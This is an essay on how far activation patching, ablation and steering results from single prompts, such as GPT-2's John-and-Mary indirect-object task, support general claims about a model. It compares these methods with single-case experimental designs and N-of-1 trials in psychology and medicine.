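# Generalizing from Single-Example Interventions to Claims about a Whole Model

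## Interventions on one input and the claims drawn from them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. Much of its evidence comes from interventions, in which a researcher changes some of the numbers inside a language model as it processes an input, then records the effect on the output. Often the input is a single sentence, and when the output changes as predicted, the researcher describes the result as a fact about the model. How much does one such result establish, and what further evidence is needed for a claim about the model's general behaviour?

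GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", as most readers would. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) turned sentences of this form into a test case for the field in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They named the task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". The short rule "predict the name of the person who isn't giving" solves it.

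### Patching an activation

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The John and Mary sentence has fourteen tokens, counting the comma. GPT-2 small passes these through twelve layers. It keeps a list of 768 numbers at every token position, and each layer reads the lists and adds to them. The numbers at a given layer and position are an activation. In each layer, twelve attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The model gives tokens with higher logits a higher probability of coming next.

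The model's preference for "Mary" over "John" is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library that many interpretability researchers use, measures it on a close variant of the sentence: "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The difference is 3.34, which makes "Mary" about 28 times as probable as "John". Changing the second "John" to "Mary", so that Mary gives the bag, changes the difference to −3.20, which means the model favours "John".

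Activation patching exploits such a pair. The researcher runs the model on the sentence where John gives the bag and saves the activations. A run on the sentence where Mary gives it supplies the comparison. Then comes a third run, again on the sentence where Mary gives the bag, but at one layer and one position the researcher overwrites the activation with the saved one and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the preference swings back toward "Mary", the patched activation carried something that distinguishes the two sentences. A simple score expresses how far it swings:

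recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Here "clean" is the difference on the sentence that supplied the activations, and "corrupted" is the difference on the altered sentence without the patch. A patch that raised the difference from −3.20 to zero would score 0.49, about halfway back to the clean value.

Some of the results follow from the set-up alone. The two sentences are identical up to the second name, and a position can read only from itself and earlier positions, so patching anything before that name has no effect. Patching the second name before the first layer is the same as changing the word in the input, so it must restore the preference in full. The results of patching at later layers are more informative. TransformerLens found that patching the second name works in the early layers, but around layers 7 and 8 the relevant information moves to the final token,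 "to", so the researcher has to patch that token from there on.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the version above denoising. It tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour. The reverse experiment, noising, copies an activation from the altered sentence into the original one and tests whether the original activation was necessary to keep the behaviour. The two tests can give different results. If the answer depends on two components that must both work, breaking either one ruins the answer, but repairing only one doesn't restore it. When either component is enough by itself, repairing one restores the answer and breaking only one has no effect.

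### Ablation, steering and circuits

Ablation removes a component's contribution, most crudely by setting its output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on the component's average output as a constant, so they substituted an average. They took it over sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the information that one name occurs twice. Even careful ablation can mislead. When they ablated all the heads that copy the answer to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the answer instead.

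In steering, the researcher picks a fixed direction v, often the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of inputs, and replaces an activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Unlike a patch, which comes from one particular sentence, v stays the same for every input. People who build a steering vector usually want it to work on inputs they have not seen, so whether its effect generalizes matters from the start.

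A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a task. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for indirect object identification made up of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that a name has occurred before, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

To check a circuit, researchers ablate or patch everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. That share is the circuit's faithfulness. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give the usual formula:

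f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

C is the circuit, G is the full model, and m is the task score, here the logit difference. "Empty" is the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the empty model. Values above 1 or below 0 can occur.

Wang and colleagues used a simpler ratio. The full model averaged 3.56 on their sentences and the circuit averaged 0.46 less, so they reported that the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. The formula gives the same number if the empty model scores zero. If the empty model instead scored −3.55, the average for the altered sentences in the TransformerLens tutorial, a circuit with the same score of 3.10 would have a faithfulness of 0.94. More importantly, m is an average over many sentences. A faithfulness of 0.87 could come either from a circuit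 that recovers most of the preference on every sentence or from one that recovers all of it on most sentences and none on the rest.

### Five claims of increasing reach

Suppose a researcher patches the activation at "to" in a late layer, using only the John and Mary sentence, and the preference changes as predicted. The researcher might then make at least five claims in the write-up.

1. The edit changed this run. The preference moved from one name to the other, once.
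2. The edit reliably changes the output on this prompt. Anyone who repeats it on the same sentence gets the same shift.
3. The mechanism exists on some inputs. There is at least one sentence on which GPT-2 small reaches its answer by carrying information about the repeated name to the final position. This is an existence claim.
4. The mechanism operates on most inputs of the task. It does the work on most sentences in which one person gives something to another. This is a prevalence claim, a claim about a share.
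5. The mechanism governs the model's behaviour generally. Whenever GPT-2 small has to work out who receives what, in any wording and any kind of text, this is how it does so.

Showing that an effect seen in a single run is reliable on the same prompt takes little work, but it requires some care over method. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of scoring rule and the way of altering the input can change interpretability results. An effect that appears under only one scoring rule is unlikely to be reliable.

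The existence claim needs only one input, but it is a claim about a mechanism, and the John and Mary patch is weaker evidence about the mechanism than it seems. Swapping the giver changes both which name occurs twice and where in the sentence that name first appears, so a successful patch doesn't show which change matters. Wang and colleagues separated the two with further sentences that varied one and held the other fixed. Both mattered, but position mattered more. The claim that the model carries the repeated name to the last token, a natural reading of the single patch, would therefore have been partly wrong.

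More work on the same sentence does not help establish the prevalence claim, because even a thousand further patches on John and Mary would not show what happens with Lisa and Katie. The researcher has to test other sentences and say which sentences the claim is about.

Ordinary scientific prose hides these differences. For example, the sentence "GPT-2 small finds the indirect object by copying the name that has not been repeated" describes the model in the present tense and mentions no inputs. Someone who has patched one sentence can write this in good faith and mean the existence claim, but most readers will take it as a statement about how the model behaves generally. The writer hasn't said anything false, exactly, but the evidence supports only the claim at the top of the list, and readers will infer the one at the bottom.

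Even the simpler claim that the model "does" the task needs an accuracy figure. On 100,000 sentences from Wang and colleagues' templates, GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, the blogger ronakrm ran it on all of the roughly 9 million sentences that can be built from the original names, places and objects and one family of templates, and found that it preferred the wrong name in 1.348% of them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which introduces the task with the same sentence about John, Mary and the drink, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the model. Differences in scoring or in the choice of sentences may explain much of the gap.

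The errors also cluster. With Lisa as the giver and Katie as the recipient, the average logit difference is 0.02, so the model has almost no preference on average. ronakrm summarizes this as "For Lisa, GPT-2 does not do IOI", using the common abbreviation for the task. This summary also overgeneralizes, but from a failure rather than a success, since the average difference is well above zero, at 1.8, when Lisa gives to anyone other than Katie.

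Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, tried to measure how common strong wording is. They graded the language of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers by causal strength and compared it with the strength of the methods behind the claims. About half of the claims could be read as claiming more than the method supports. Their coding scheme counts "THE circuit" and "These heads perform the IOI task" among the strongest phrases. The figure is rough, because a language model did the main grading, and the share fell from 53.5% to 41.9% when the same model regraded the claims through an automated procedure. Joshi and colleagues also warn against taking the figure as a sign that the papers' findings are unreliable. Their scale grades kinds of causal evidence, so a paper could pass it and still make claims about "the model" after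 testing very few prompts. They list that fault separately, as a step from local sensitivity to a global causal role.

The phrase "the IOI circuit" also implies that there is only one circuit to find. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) traces this use of the definite article through the literature. Rai and colleagues point out that the standard search procedure builds in the same assumption, because it averages each connection's importance over all the examples and returns a single circuit without checking whether the model processes the examples in the same way. Their tests, among others, have since given reason to think that the model sometimes processes them differently.

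### Runs, models and prompts

"Does it generalize?" can mean three different things, and an experiment that answers one of them may be silent on the others.

Generalizing from one intervention can mean predicting what happens when the same prompt is run again. With fixed weights and a fixed input, the logits are the same each time apart from rounding, so a second run of the John and Mary patch adds almost no information. Repetition matters more when the researcher samples the model's output tokens at random according to their probabilities, because the output then varies.

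One question is whether a finding about one model holds for others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats this as the central problem and defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. He compared small models that differed only in their random starting values, looking for attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. These heads emerged at about the same point in training in each model, but their location in the network varied considerably more. Wang and colleagues saw a hint of the same difficulty in a brief look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, where some of the heads that directly influence the answer do not attend to the two names. Trott notes that one could also add prompts to his definition, which would complicate matters further.

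The main question is whether a finding from one prompt holds for other prompts given to the same model. Heimersheim and Nanda say that patching results do not support claims about behaviour outside the prompts tested. TransformerLens recommends starting with one concrete example and then checking that the analysis generalizes. This is sensible advice if the check is done, though that is the harder step. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) had thirteen philosophy graduate students try a related technique that reads intermediate activations as words. Of the ten who finished, nine found signs of something interesting on their own prompts. They struggled to design an experiment that went beyond the single prompt, and one could not see how to draw "firm conclusions about general trends in model behavior".

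Even before any intervention, a model can behave quite differently on prompts that look alike. Across the eight sentences in the TransformerLens tutorial, the logit difference in favour of the right name ranges from 1.72 to 5.77. It is 1.72 for "When Dan and Sid went to the shops, Sid gave an apple to" and 5.28 for the version in which Dan gives the apple. The tutorial's plot of where patching works averages over all eight sentences but labels its axis with the words of the first, which is about John and Mary. The tutorial calls this an abuse of notation, but a reader who skipped that remark would take the plot for a result about that one sentence.

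A claim about other prompts therefore needs a target population, the set of inputs it is meant to cover. For the John and Mary patch, this could be the sentences that fit a list of templates, every English sentence in which one person gives something to another, or all text. A computer can run through every template sentence, but the wider populations have no such list, and a small edit to a template sentence is enough to leave the list. Wang and colleagues inserted one short sentence that mentions the recipient again, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and the gift. The share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%.

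## Single-case experiments in psychology and medicine

Psychologists and doctors often have to reach conclusions from one subject, and they use single-case experiments to do so. A disorder may be too rare for a large trial, or a patient may want to know whether a drug works for her, which she can't learn from a trial's average result. Researchers who run these experiments ask whether the treatment caused the change in this subject, and separately whether it would have the same effect on others. These two questions are easy to confuse when someone patches a single prompt.

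The case is usually one person, though it can be a classroom or a school. The researcher measures the same outcome many times, with and without the treatment, and compares the case with itself. The What Works Clearinghouse, which the US Department of Education founded in 2002 to review education research, has detailed standards for judging such experiments. A panel of experts drafted the first version in *Single-Case Designs Technical Documentation* (Kratochwill, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2010), and the Clearinghouse revised the standards in Version 5.0 of its handbook (What Works Clearinghouse, 2022).

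### Withdrawing the treatment

Kratochwill and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with a child who has tantrums. Observers divide each session into ten-second intervals and record the share of intervals that contain a tantrum. Over eleven sessions without treatment, the share averages 66% and stays between 50% and 75%. This baseline supports the prediction that, without treatment, the share in later sessions would fall between roughly 50% and 80%. When treatment begins, the share drops below its lowest baseline value.

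So far this is an AB design, where A is the baseline and B is the treatment. The prediction has failed, but the treatment may not be the reason. A disruptive classmate might have left the school that week (researchers call such outside events "history"). The child might have been growing out of tantrums. Parents also tend to seek help when a problem is at its worst, so some improvement was likely anyway (regression toward the mean). The child might have grown used to the observers, or the observers might have become less strict about what counts as a tantrum.

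To deal with these possibilities, the researcher withdraws the treatment. If the tantrums return to their old range, the baseline apparently would have continued without treatment, which verifies the prediction. The researcher then restarts the treatment, and a second drop in tantrums replicates the effect. The full sequence, called an ABAB design, contains three switches between conditions, and the effect could fail to appear at any of them.

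Few rival explanations can account for changes in the tantrums when the treatment starts, stops and starts again. If the child were just growing out of tantrums, they wouldn't return when the treatment stopped. An outside event would have to start, stop and start again at the same times as the treatment. If unrelated events had a one-in-ten chance of moving the tantrums in the expected direction at each switch, and the switches were independent, the chance of three such coincidences would be one in a thousand.

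Repeating a treatment cannot rule out the effects of anything that always accompanies it. If one teacher runs every baseline session and another runs every treatment session, the child may be responding to the teacher, and switching between baseline and treatment more times won't show whether the teacher or the treatment caused the change. The What Works Clearinghouse fails a study with this kind of confound, however often the effect recurs.

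The ABAB design also needs a behaviour that can revert when the treatment is withdrawn. A pupil who has learned to add fractions will not forget how when the lessons stop. Withdrawal can also be hard to defend ethically, for example when the treatment has stopped a child from injuring himself.

### Staggering and alternating treatments

The multiple-baseline design starts the treatment at different times instead of withdrawing it. Suppose three pupils who cannot add fractions take a short test in every session. Lessons begin after session 6 for the first pupil, after session 11 for the second and after session 16 for the third. If each pupil improves only when their own lessons begin, a change at the school is an unlikely cause, since it would probably have affected all three at once. Practice on the tests is also an unlikely cause, because the third pupil took sixteen of them without improving.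 The design also works with several behaviours or settings of one person instead of several people.

This argument depends mainly on the pupils who are still waiting. The Clearinghouse therefore requires researchers to measure every case before anyone receives the treatment, and to measure the waiting cases again once another case has started. In one of its examples of a failing study, the researcher starts measuring the third of three children only when the first is halfway through treatment. Three unconnected AB experiments have the same defect, and Kratochwill and colleagues warn that repeating AB designs in separate studies would not usually support a causal conclusion. A different problem arises if the second pupil improves when the first pupil's lessons start. The first pupil may be passing on what he has learned, or something else may have happened that week.

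In an alternating-treatments design, the researcher switches rapidly between conditions, for example daily. Both conditions then cover the same weeks, so gradual changes such as maturation affect them about equally. An outside event could be mistaken for a treatment effect only if it followed the same alternation. The main danger is carryover, in which one condition still affects the subject during the next, as when a drug remains in the blood on a day without it. When a design alternates two or more treatments, the Clearinghouse asks a subject expert whether carryover is likely and fails the finding if the expert and the reviewer agree that it is. It also allows no more than two consecutive measurements under the same condition, unless the researcher randomized the order without restriction. A random order also permits a randomization test, which compares the observed result with what other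 possible orders would have given.

### The Clearinghouse's rules

The 2010 and 2022 standards both require at least three attempts to demonstrate an effect, at three different points in time. An ABAB design just meets this requirement, but AB and ABA designs do not. Kratochwill and colleagues acknowledge that the number three reflects a convention in textbooks and published research and has no formal basis.

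A study that meets the requirement can pass with or without reservations, depending largely on how many measurements it has in each phase. A phase is an unbroken period under one condition.

| Design | Minimum structure | Pass without reservations, 2010 | Pass without reservations, 2022 | Pass with reservations, both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABAB | Four phases | Five measurements in every phase | Six in the first baseline, five in each other phase | Three in every phase |
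| Multiple baseline | Three baselines, with treatment starting at three different times | Five in every phase | Six in every baseline, five in every treatment phase | Three in every phase |
| Alternating treatments | Rapid alternation between conditions | Five rounds of the alternation | Five measurements per condition | Four rounds (2010) or four measurements per condition (2022) |

Version 4.0 (2017) still required at least five measurements per phase in multiple-baseline designs. Version 5.0 raised the baseline minimum to six because the Clearinghouse wanted reviewers to have enough data to see the initial pattern. It also introduced an exception that allows three measurements in any phase of an ABAB or multiple-baseline design if all three are identical.

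Even with enough measurements for a fair test, someone has to judge whether the treatment worked. In 2010 the panel assigned this judgment to at least two trained reviewers, who read six features from a graph of the raw data. Level is the mean of a phase, trend is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through it, and variability is the scatter of the measurements around that line. Immediacy compares the last three measurements of one phase with the first three of the next. Overlap is the proportion of measurements in one phase that fall within the range of the previous phase. Consistency is the similarity between phases under the same condition, such as the two baselines in an ABAB design.

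The tantrum graph is strong on all of these. Tantrums were becoming more frequent during the first baseline, and its last three sessions averaged 70%, so the treatment had to reverse a trend. Each switch brought an immediate change. The only overlap was a single measurement of 10%, between the first treatment phase and the second baseline.

Reviewers then rated the evidence as strong if there were three demonstrations of the effect and no failures, moderate if there were three demonstrations and at least one failure, and absent if there were fewer than three demonstrations. An ABAB experiment has only three switches between phases, so a single failure leaves two demonstrations and the rating falls to no evidence. Researchers who want room for a failure therefore have to plan more phases or more cases.

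Version 4.1, which the Clearinghouse presented in January 2020, replaced these verdicts with calculated effect sizes. Kratochwill, Horner and colleagues (2021), in *Single-case design standards*, criticized that version and recommended visual analysis for checking a study's design. Version 5.0 moved closer to this recommendation by adding a numerical check meant to resemble a reviewer's judgement of the graph. The check uses a statistic called the nonoverlap of all pairs. To look for a trend in the baseline, the reviewer pairs each of its last three measurements with each earlier one and calculates the share of pairs in which the later measurement is better, counting a tie as half.

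Suppose a pupil's six baseline scores are 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7. Pairing each of the last three scores with each of the first three gives nine pairs. The later score is higher in eight pairs and equal in one, which counts as half, so the result is 8.5/9, or 0.94. This pupil was already improving before the lessons began. The Clearinghouse sets the limit at 0.85, and a study above it can pass only with reservations. For ABAB designs, the same limit applies when comparing the first baseline with the second, to check that the behaviour reverted. The Clearinghouse describes 0.85 as "relatively arbitrary" and intends it to catch only egregious problems.

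### The objection to five measurements

The research division of the Council for Exceptional Children, a US organization for special education, objected to the five-measurement minimum while Version 4.0 was in force. Its position statement, *Negative Effects of Minimum Requirements for Data Points in Multiple Baseline Designs* (Harris, Stevenson and Kauffman, 2019), argues that the number of measurements should depend on how much the behaviour varies. For decades, researchers had accepted three measurements if these were stable and collected more if they were not. Pupils usually enter such a study because earlier tests and schoolwork show that they cannot do the task, so the researcher often has other evidence of stability.

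Extra measurements also have drawbacks. A pupil who cannot write an argumentative essay has to fail at it five times before receiving any help, and if a child is biting others or injuring himself, a longer baseline means more injuries. Harris and colleagues add that long baselines can distort the result. Bored or discouraged pupils may do worse on each test, which makes the later lessons look more effective than they were, while pupils tired by repeated tests after the lessons may make them look less effective. Harris and colleagues suggest that the experts behind the rule came mainly from research on behaviour, where five observations of something like eye contact are quick to collect. Some journal editors and reviewers had nevertheless begun to refuse otherwise sound studies with only three or four measurements per phase.

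Harris and colleagues wanted three or four stable measurements to be enough for a baseline when the researcher could also cite prior evidence of stability, a risk of harm or a risk of distortion. Version 5.0 includes only part of this proposal. Three zeros in a row now count as an adequate baseline, but a pupil who scores 0, 1 and 0 needs three more tests for the study to pass without reservations. That is one more than under the old rule, although a reviewer would probably learn very little from those tests.

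### From one subject to others

Even a flawless ABAB experiment shows only that the treatment worked for that child. The Clearinghouse can give one child's experiment its highest design rating, but its method for calculating an effect size requires at least three individuals. Without an effect size, the finding cannot count toward a rating of the treatment's effectiveness.

Most of the field's thinking about generality goes back to the psychologist Murray Sidman, whose *Tactics of Scientific Research* (1960) distinguishes direct from systematic replication. In direct replication, the researcher repeats the experiment under the same conditions. Success with the same subject shows that the effect is reliable, and success with several similar subjects shows that the first subject was not unusual. In systematic replication, the researcher deliberately changes something, such as the setting, the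 therapist or the type of subject. If the effect persists, it is more general than the first experiment could show. If it disappears, the change may have exposed a limit, though a failure is hard to interpret when several things changed at once.

*A Retrospective Consecutive Controlled Case Series Analysis of the Assessment and Treatment of Elopement* (2024) describes a hospital programme for children with autism who eloped, the clinical term for running away from carers. Therapists first treated the children under tightly controlled conditions, then held sessions in other places, including the community. Once a treatment had cut attempts to run away by at least 80% and kept them low, other therapists, ward staff and the children's carers delivered it too, because it would have been of little use to the family if it worked only for the original therapist.

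Kratochwill and colleagues turned the demand for replication into a rule for combining studies. Reviewers needed at least five papers from at least three research teams in three different places, with at least twenty experiments in total. In *What's New in Version 4.1 of the WWC Standards and Procedures Handbooks?*, Valentine, Taylor and Caverly explain that the research on a treatment often failed this "5-3-20 rule" and so contributed nothing to the treatment's rating. Version 4.1 of the handbook dropped the rule, and Version 5.0 did not restore it.

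The Clearinghouse now converts single-case results to the scale used for group experiments and takes a weighted average. A rating of strong evidence still requires more than one site and at least 350 individuals. When the Clearinghouse combines several studies of a treatment, 20 individuals across several sites can be enough for moderate evidence, if most of the weight comes from findings that passed without reservations. The criteria no longer require separate research teams, which seems a loss, since a second team is the best protection against an effect that depends on how one laboratory does things.

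A weighted average also leaves out how much the effect varies. Valentine and colleagues explain that estimating this variation takes ten to fifteen studies and the Clearinghouse often has three or fewer, so it chose a method that does not estimate the variation.

### N-of-1 trials

In medicine, the single-case experiment is called an N-of-1 trial. One patient takes a drug for some weeks and a placebo for some weeks, in random order, and repeats the pair of periods several times. Ideally, neither the patient nor the doctor knows which is which until the end. The method suits long-lasting, stable conditions and drugs that act and wear off quickly. If the disease clears up by itself or the drug cures it, there is nothing left to compare in the later periods.

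When many patients complete the same trial, researchers can combine the results without losing sight of the individuals. A common model assumes that patient i has a true benefit θᵢ, and that these benefits vary from patient to patient around a mean μ with variance τ². If the patient's average benefit over nᵢ pairs of periods is dᵢ, and results from single pairs vary around the patient's true benefit with variance σ², the best estimate for that patient is

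θ̂ᵢ = wᵢdᵢ + (1 − wᵢ)μ, where wᵢ = τ² / (τ² + σ²/nᵢ)

Suppose a painkiller lowers pain by 1 point on average across all patients, but by 3 points in one patient's trial of three pairs. If τ² is 1 and σ² is 3, then w is one half, and the estimated effect for this patient is 2 points, with the remaining 1 point of her result attributed to chance.

Generalizing from one patient to others depends most on τ², which describes how much patients differ in their responses. When τ² is close to zero, patients respond almost identically, so a careful trial on one is a good guide to the next, but the trial provides little information about anyone else if τ² is large. No amount of further testing on a single patient can show whether τ² is small or large, because that depends on how other patients respond.

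### Chosen subjects and consecutive ones

Critics of single-case research have long objected that a handful of chosen subjects does not represent a population. Defenders reply that studies rarely have only one participant. *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions* (2013) puts the typical number at around six, and some studies have forty or more. Defenders also argue that large groups are sometimes impossible to assemble. Harris and colleagues note that nine of the thirteen disability categories in US special education each cover less than 1% of school-age children.

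One reply to the criticism that single-case results may not generalize is that group averages can hide differences between people. A treatment may help some people and do nothing for others, and single-case researchers can describe who responded and who did not. *The benefits of single-subject research designs and multi-methodological approaches for neuroscience research* (2023) concedes that an experiment on one subject has no generality until others replicate it, but adds that group experiments often need similar replication. That is fair, since many group experiments also recruit whoever is available, but it doesn't make six subjects picked because they seemed promising a better guide to everyone else.

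How a researcher chooses cases matters more than how many there are. If a clinic treats twenty children and succeeds with six, but the staff write up only the successes, readers see a treatment that worked in six cases out of six. Each case has a convincing and accurate ABAB graph, but together the graphs give readers a badly wrong impression of how often the treatment works.

*The Consecutive Controlled Case Series* (Hagopian, 2020) describes a method meant to stop researchers from reporting only their successes. They run a single-case experiment on each patient in a series and report every case, whatever the outcome. A clinic that succeeded with six patients out of twenty would have to report the fourteen failures too, and a statistician could then estimate how often the treatment works on such patients. With enough cases, researchers can also compare the successes with the failures to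 look for characteristics that predict who will respond. Researchers can assemble a series from old records, but enrolling patients as they arrive makes it harder to leave out a disappointing case.

*The role of re‐presentation in the treatment of liquid expulsion* (2026) reports a series of the second kind. The clinicians consecutively enrolled children who spat out liquids and met their entry criteria. To test whether presenting the liquid again after a child spat it out made a difference, they alternated sessions with and without this step in a randomized and counterbalanced order. For all but four children, they also used a withdrawal design to test the full treatment, which included this step. Because each child had their own experiment, the series could test cause and effect in individual children as well as how widely the result held.

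A consecutive series still represents only the people who reach the clinic. A hospital ward for severe behaviour problems tends to receive children whom other services could not help, so a treatment might succeed less often there than elsewhere. It might also succeed more often, because the ward has more staff. Either way, the success rate applies to children referred to wards of that kind, and extending it to all children with the same diagnosis requires further evidence.

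## Running a single-case experiment on one prompt

In some ways a prompt suits the single-case method better than a patient does. The case is one prompt given to one model with fixed weights, and a researcher can set up a counterpart to every other part of the tantrum experiment.

| Element | With a child | With one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated measure | Share of intervals with a tantrum | The logit difference, or a score for each sampled answer |
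| Baseline | Sessions without treatment | Runs without the edit |
| Treatment | Sessions with treatment | Runs with a patch, an ablation or a steering vector |
| Withdrawal | Stopping the treatment | Runs with the edit switched off |

A model starts every run of a prompt in the same state, so it can't mature, tire or learn from earlier runs, as a child can over ten sessions. Outside events can't affect it unless someone puts them into the prompt. Most of the explanations that the ABAB design is meant to rule out therefore don't apply.

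Regression toward the mean can still occur if a researcher picks a prompt because one randomly sampled answer to it was extreme. A bigger problem is that withdrawing the edit can't separate its effect from the effect of anything that always accompanies it.

### Repeated runs

Under greedy decoding, the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so repeated runs produce identical outputs. Six greedy baseline runs would meet the Clearinghouse's minimum for a first baseline, but they would provide only one distinct measurement.

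In practice, copies of the same run sometimes differ. Computers round their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server usually processes several requests together in a batch, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the batch size can change how the server adds the numbers. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small demonstration with the model Qwen3-8B, one prompt and greedy decoding. The output was the same in four batch settings, but in a batch of eight it diverged at token 58.

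Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, traced such differences between runs of the same prompt to near-ties between tokens. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from that word on. They also ran a reasoning model on competition mathematics problems under twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format and zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

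This matters if the edited and unedited runs differ in batch size or machine as well as in the edit. The remedy is to run both under the same settings and to include a run with the editing code active but the strength set to zero. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses its zero-strength run to check for drift between the edited set-up and the one that produced the original answers. Software can also remove the problem. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that is about 34% slower but makes even randomly sampled answers repeatable, because each request can carry its own random seed.

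When the outcome is a single token, the researcher does not need to sample, because the logits give its exact probability. Sampling is useful when the outcome is a property of a whole answer, such as its tone or whether it refuses a request, because repeated answers show how much the outcome varies on this prompt. Levin (2026), in *Single-Case Intervention Research in the Health Sciences*, warns that successive measurements of one person are correlated, which makes false positives more likely in ordinary statistical tests. Answers sampled with separate seeds in separate conversations do not have this problem, because they are independent. But twenty such answers are still one case, and an analysis that counts them as twenty cases will exaggerate how much the researcher knows.

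### Withdrawal and carry-over

An activation edit changes a model's activations during a run but not its weights, so once the researcher switches the edit off, a new run of the prompt must match the baseline. The second A phase of an ABAB experiment on an activation edit therefore only checks the software. This check is worth doing once, because it is easy to leave an edit on by mistake, but it provides no evidence about the model.

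A researcher can learn more by withdrawing the intervention partway through an answer. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered a model at the last token of the prompt and then stopped. In one example, the prompt was a request for instructions to make a drug. The model's next word was "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering. Across four models and five tasks, steering a single token often had much of the effect of steering throughout. It even influenced how models formatted a final answer after a stretch of reasoning.

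The effect could persist in two ways. The generated text stays in the conversation, and a model that has just written "Sorry" will probably continue with a refusal. The model also caches intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and the cache still holds results computed under the edit. *VERS* (2026), a method for steering reasoning models, adds a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks in an answer, and those altered states can affect the computation for every later token. Zhu and Zhu's experiments do not establish which of the two ways matters.

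A researcher could separate the routes by giving the text generated so far to an unedited model with an empty cache, which would recompute everything from the words alone. If the model still refused, the text would be enough to carry the effect. If it stopped refusing, the altered cached states must have contributed. When carry-over is not the subject of study, the simplest way to avoid it is to start every run in a new conversation. Alternating edited and unedited turns in one conversation would let the effects of an edit persist into unedited turns, just as a drug can still be in the blood on a day without a dose.

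An experimenter can also withdraw an intervention while the model is processing a single token. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) added a steering vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. Early subtraction abolished the task-specific effect, which suggests that the intervening layers had not yet turned the vector into a lasting instruction to perform the task. The effect survived only when the subtraction came late in the network, at depths where comparison vectors also began to affect the answer. Comparing complete edited and unedited runs could not have shown this.

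Weight edits persist until someone undoes them, so starting a new run does not restore the baseline. Reloading the original weights is safer than subtracting the change, which may leave small rounding errors. The researcher can confirm the restoration by checking that the logits match those from before the edit.

### Control interventions

Any edit large enough to change an answer also disturbs the model, and the disturbance may be what changed the answer. Withdrawing the edit removes both its intended effect and the disturbance, so it cannot show which one changed the answer. The researcher therefore needs to compare the edit with other edits.

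Researchers usually compare a steering vector with a random vector of the same length. In *VERS*, steering removed 99% of the expressions of doubt from a model's reasoning, while a random vector added at the same places had no such effect. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) found that steering vectors for seven behaviours in four models had much larger effects than random vectors of the same length.

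Outperforming a random vector of the same size is easier than it sounds. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's activations, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 1/√768, or 0.04, with any given vector, so the two are nearly at right angles. Passing the test shows that not every change of that size would work, but many other meaningful directions still might.

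Shih and Winnicki's team gave the model Qwen prompts with scrambled examples and used a vector to make it convert verbs to the past tense. On their scale, 0 means no improvement and 1 is the gain from copying in activations from a correct prompt at the intervention layer and all later ones. The past-tense vector scored 0.54, but three structured vectors of the same length, one of them built for a different task, scored between 0.61 and 0.67. A random vector of that length scored 0.18, so a comparison with it alone would have made the past-tense vector look successful. On a translation task in Llama, the intended vector scored 0.82 and none of the alternatives exceeded 0.09. These scores are averages over 64 prompts per model, so they describe the vectors better than a score from one prompt could.

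Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, because the model may be far more sensitive to some directions than to others. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) therefore adjusted each vector's strength until it changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. Their steering vector, meant to make a model less inclined to agree with users, beat all 320 random directions. That vector was an average of differences between paired examples, so they built a harder control by randomly flipping the sign of each difference before averaging. Four of 320 such vectors beat the original, and the result missed their strict threshold for significance. However, all four had cosines above 0.80 with the original, so this control partly compared the vector with near-copies of itself. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these cosines beside the p-value.

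Random vectors can also have effects. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one high strength and 7.8 at another. The intended vectors had much larger effects, but a single random vector gives a poor estimate of what random vectors do in general, and drawing several takes little extra effort.

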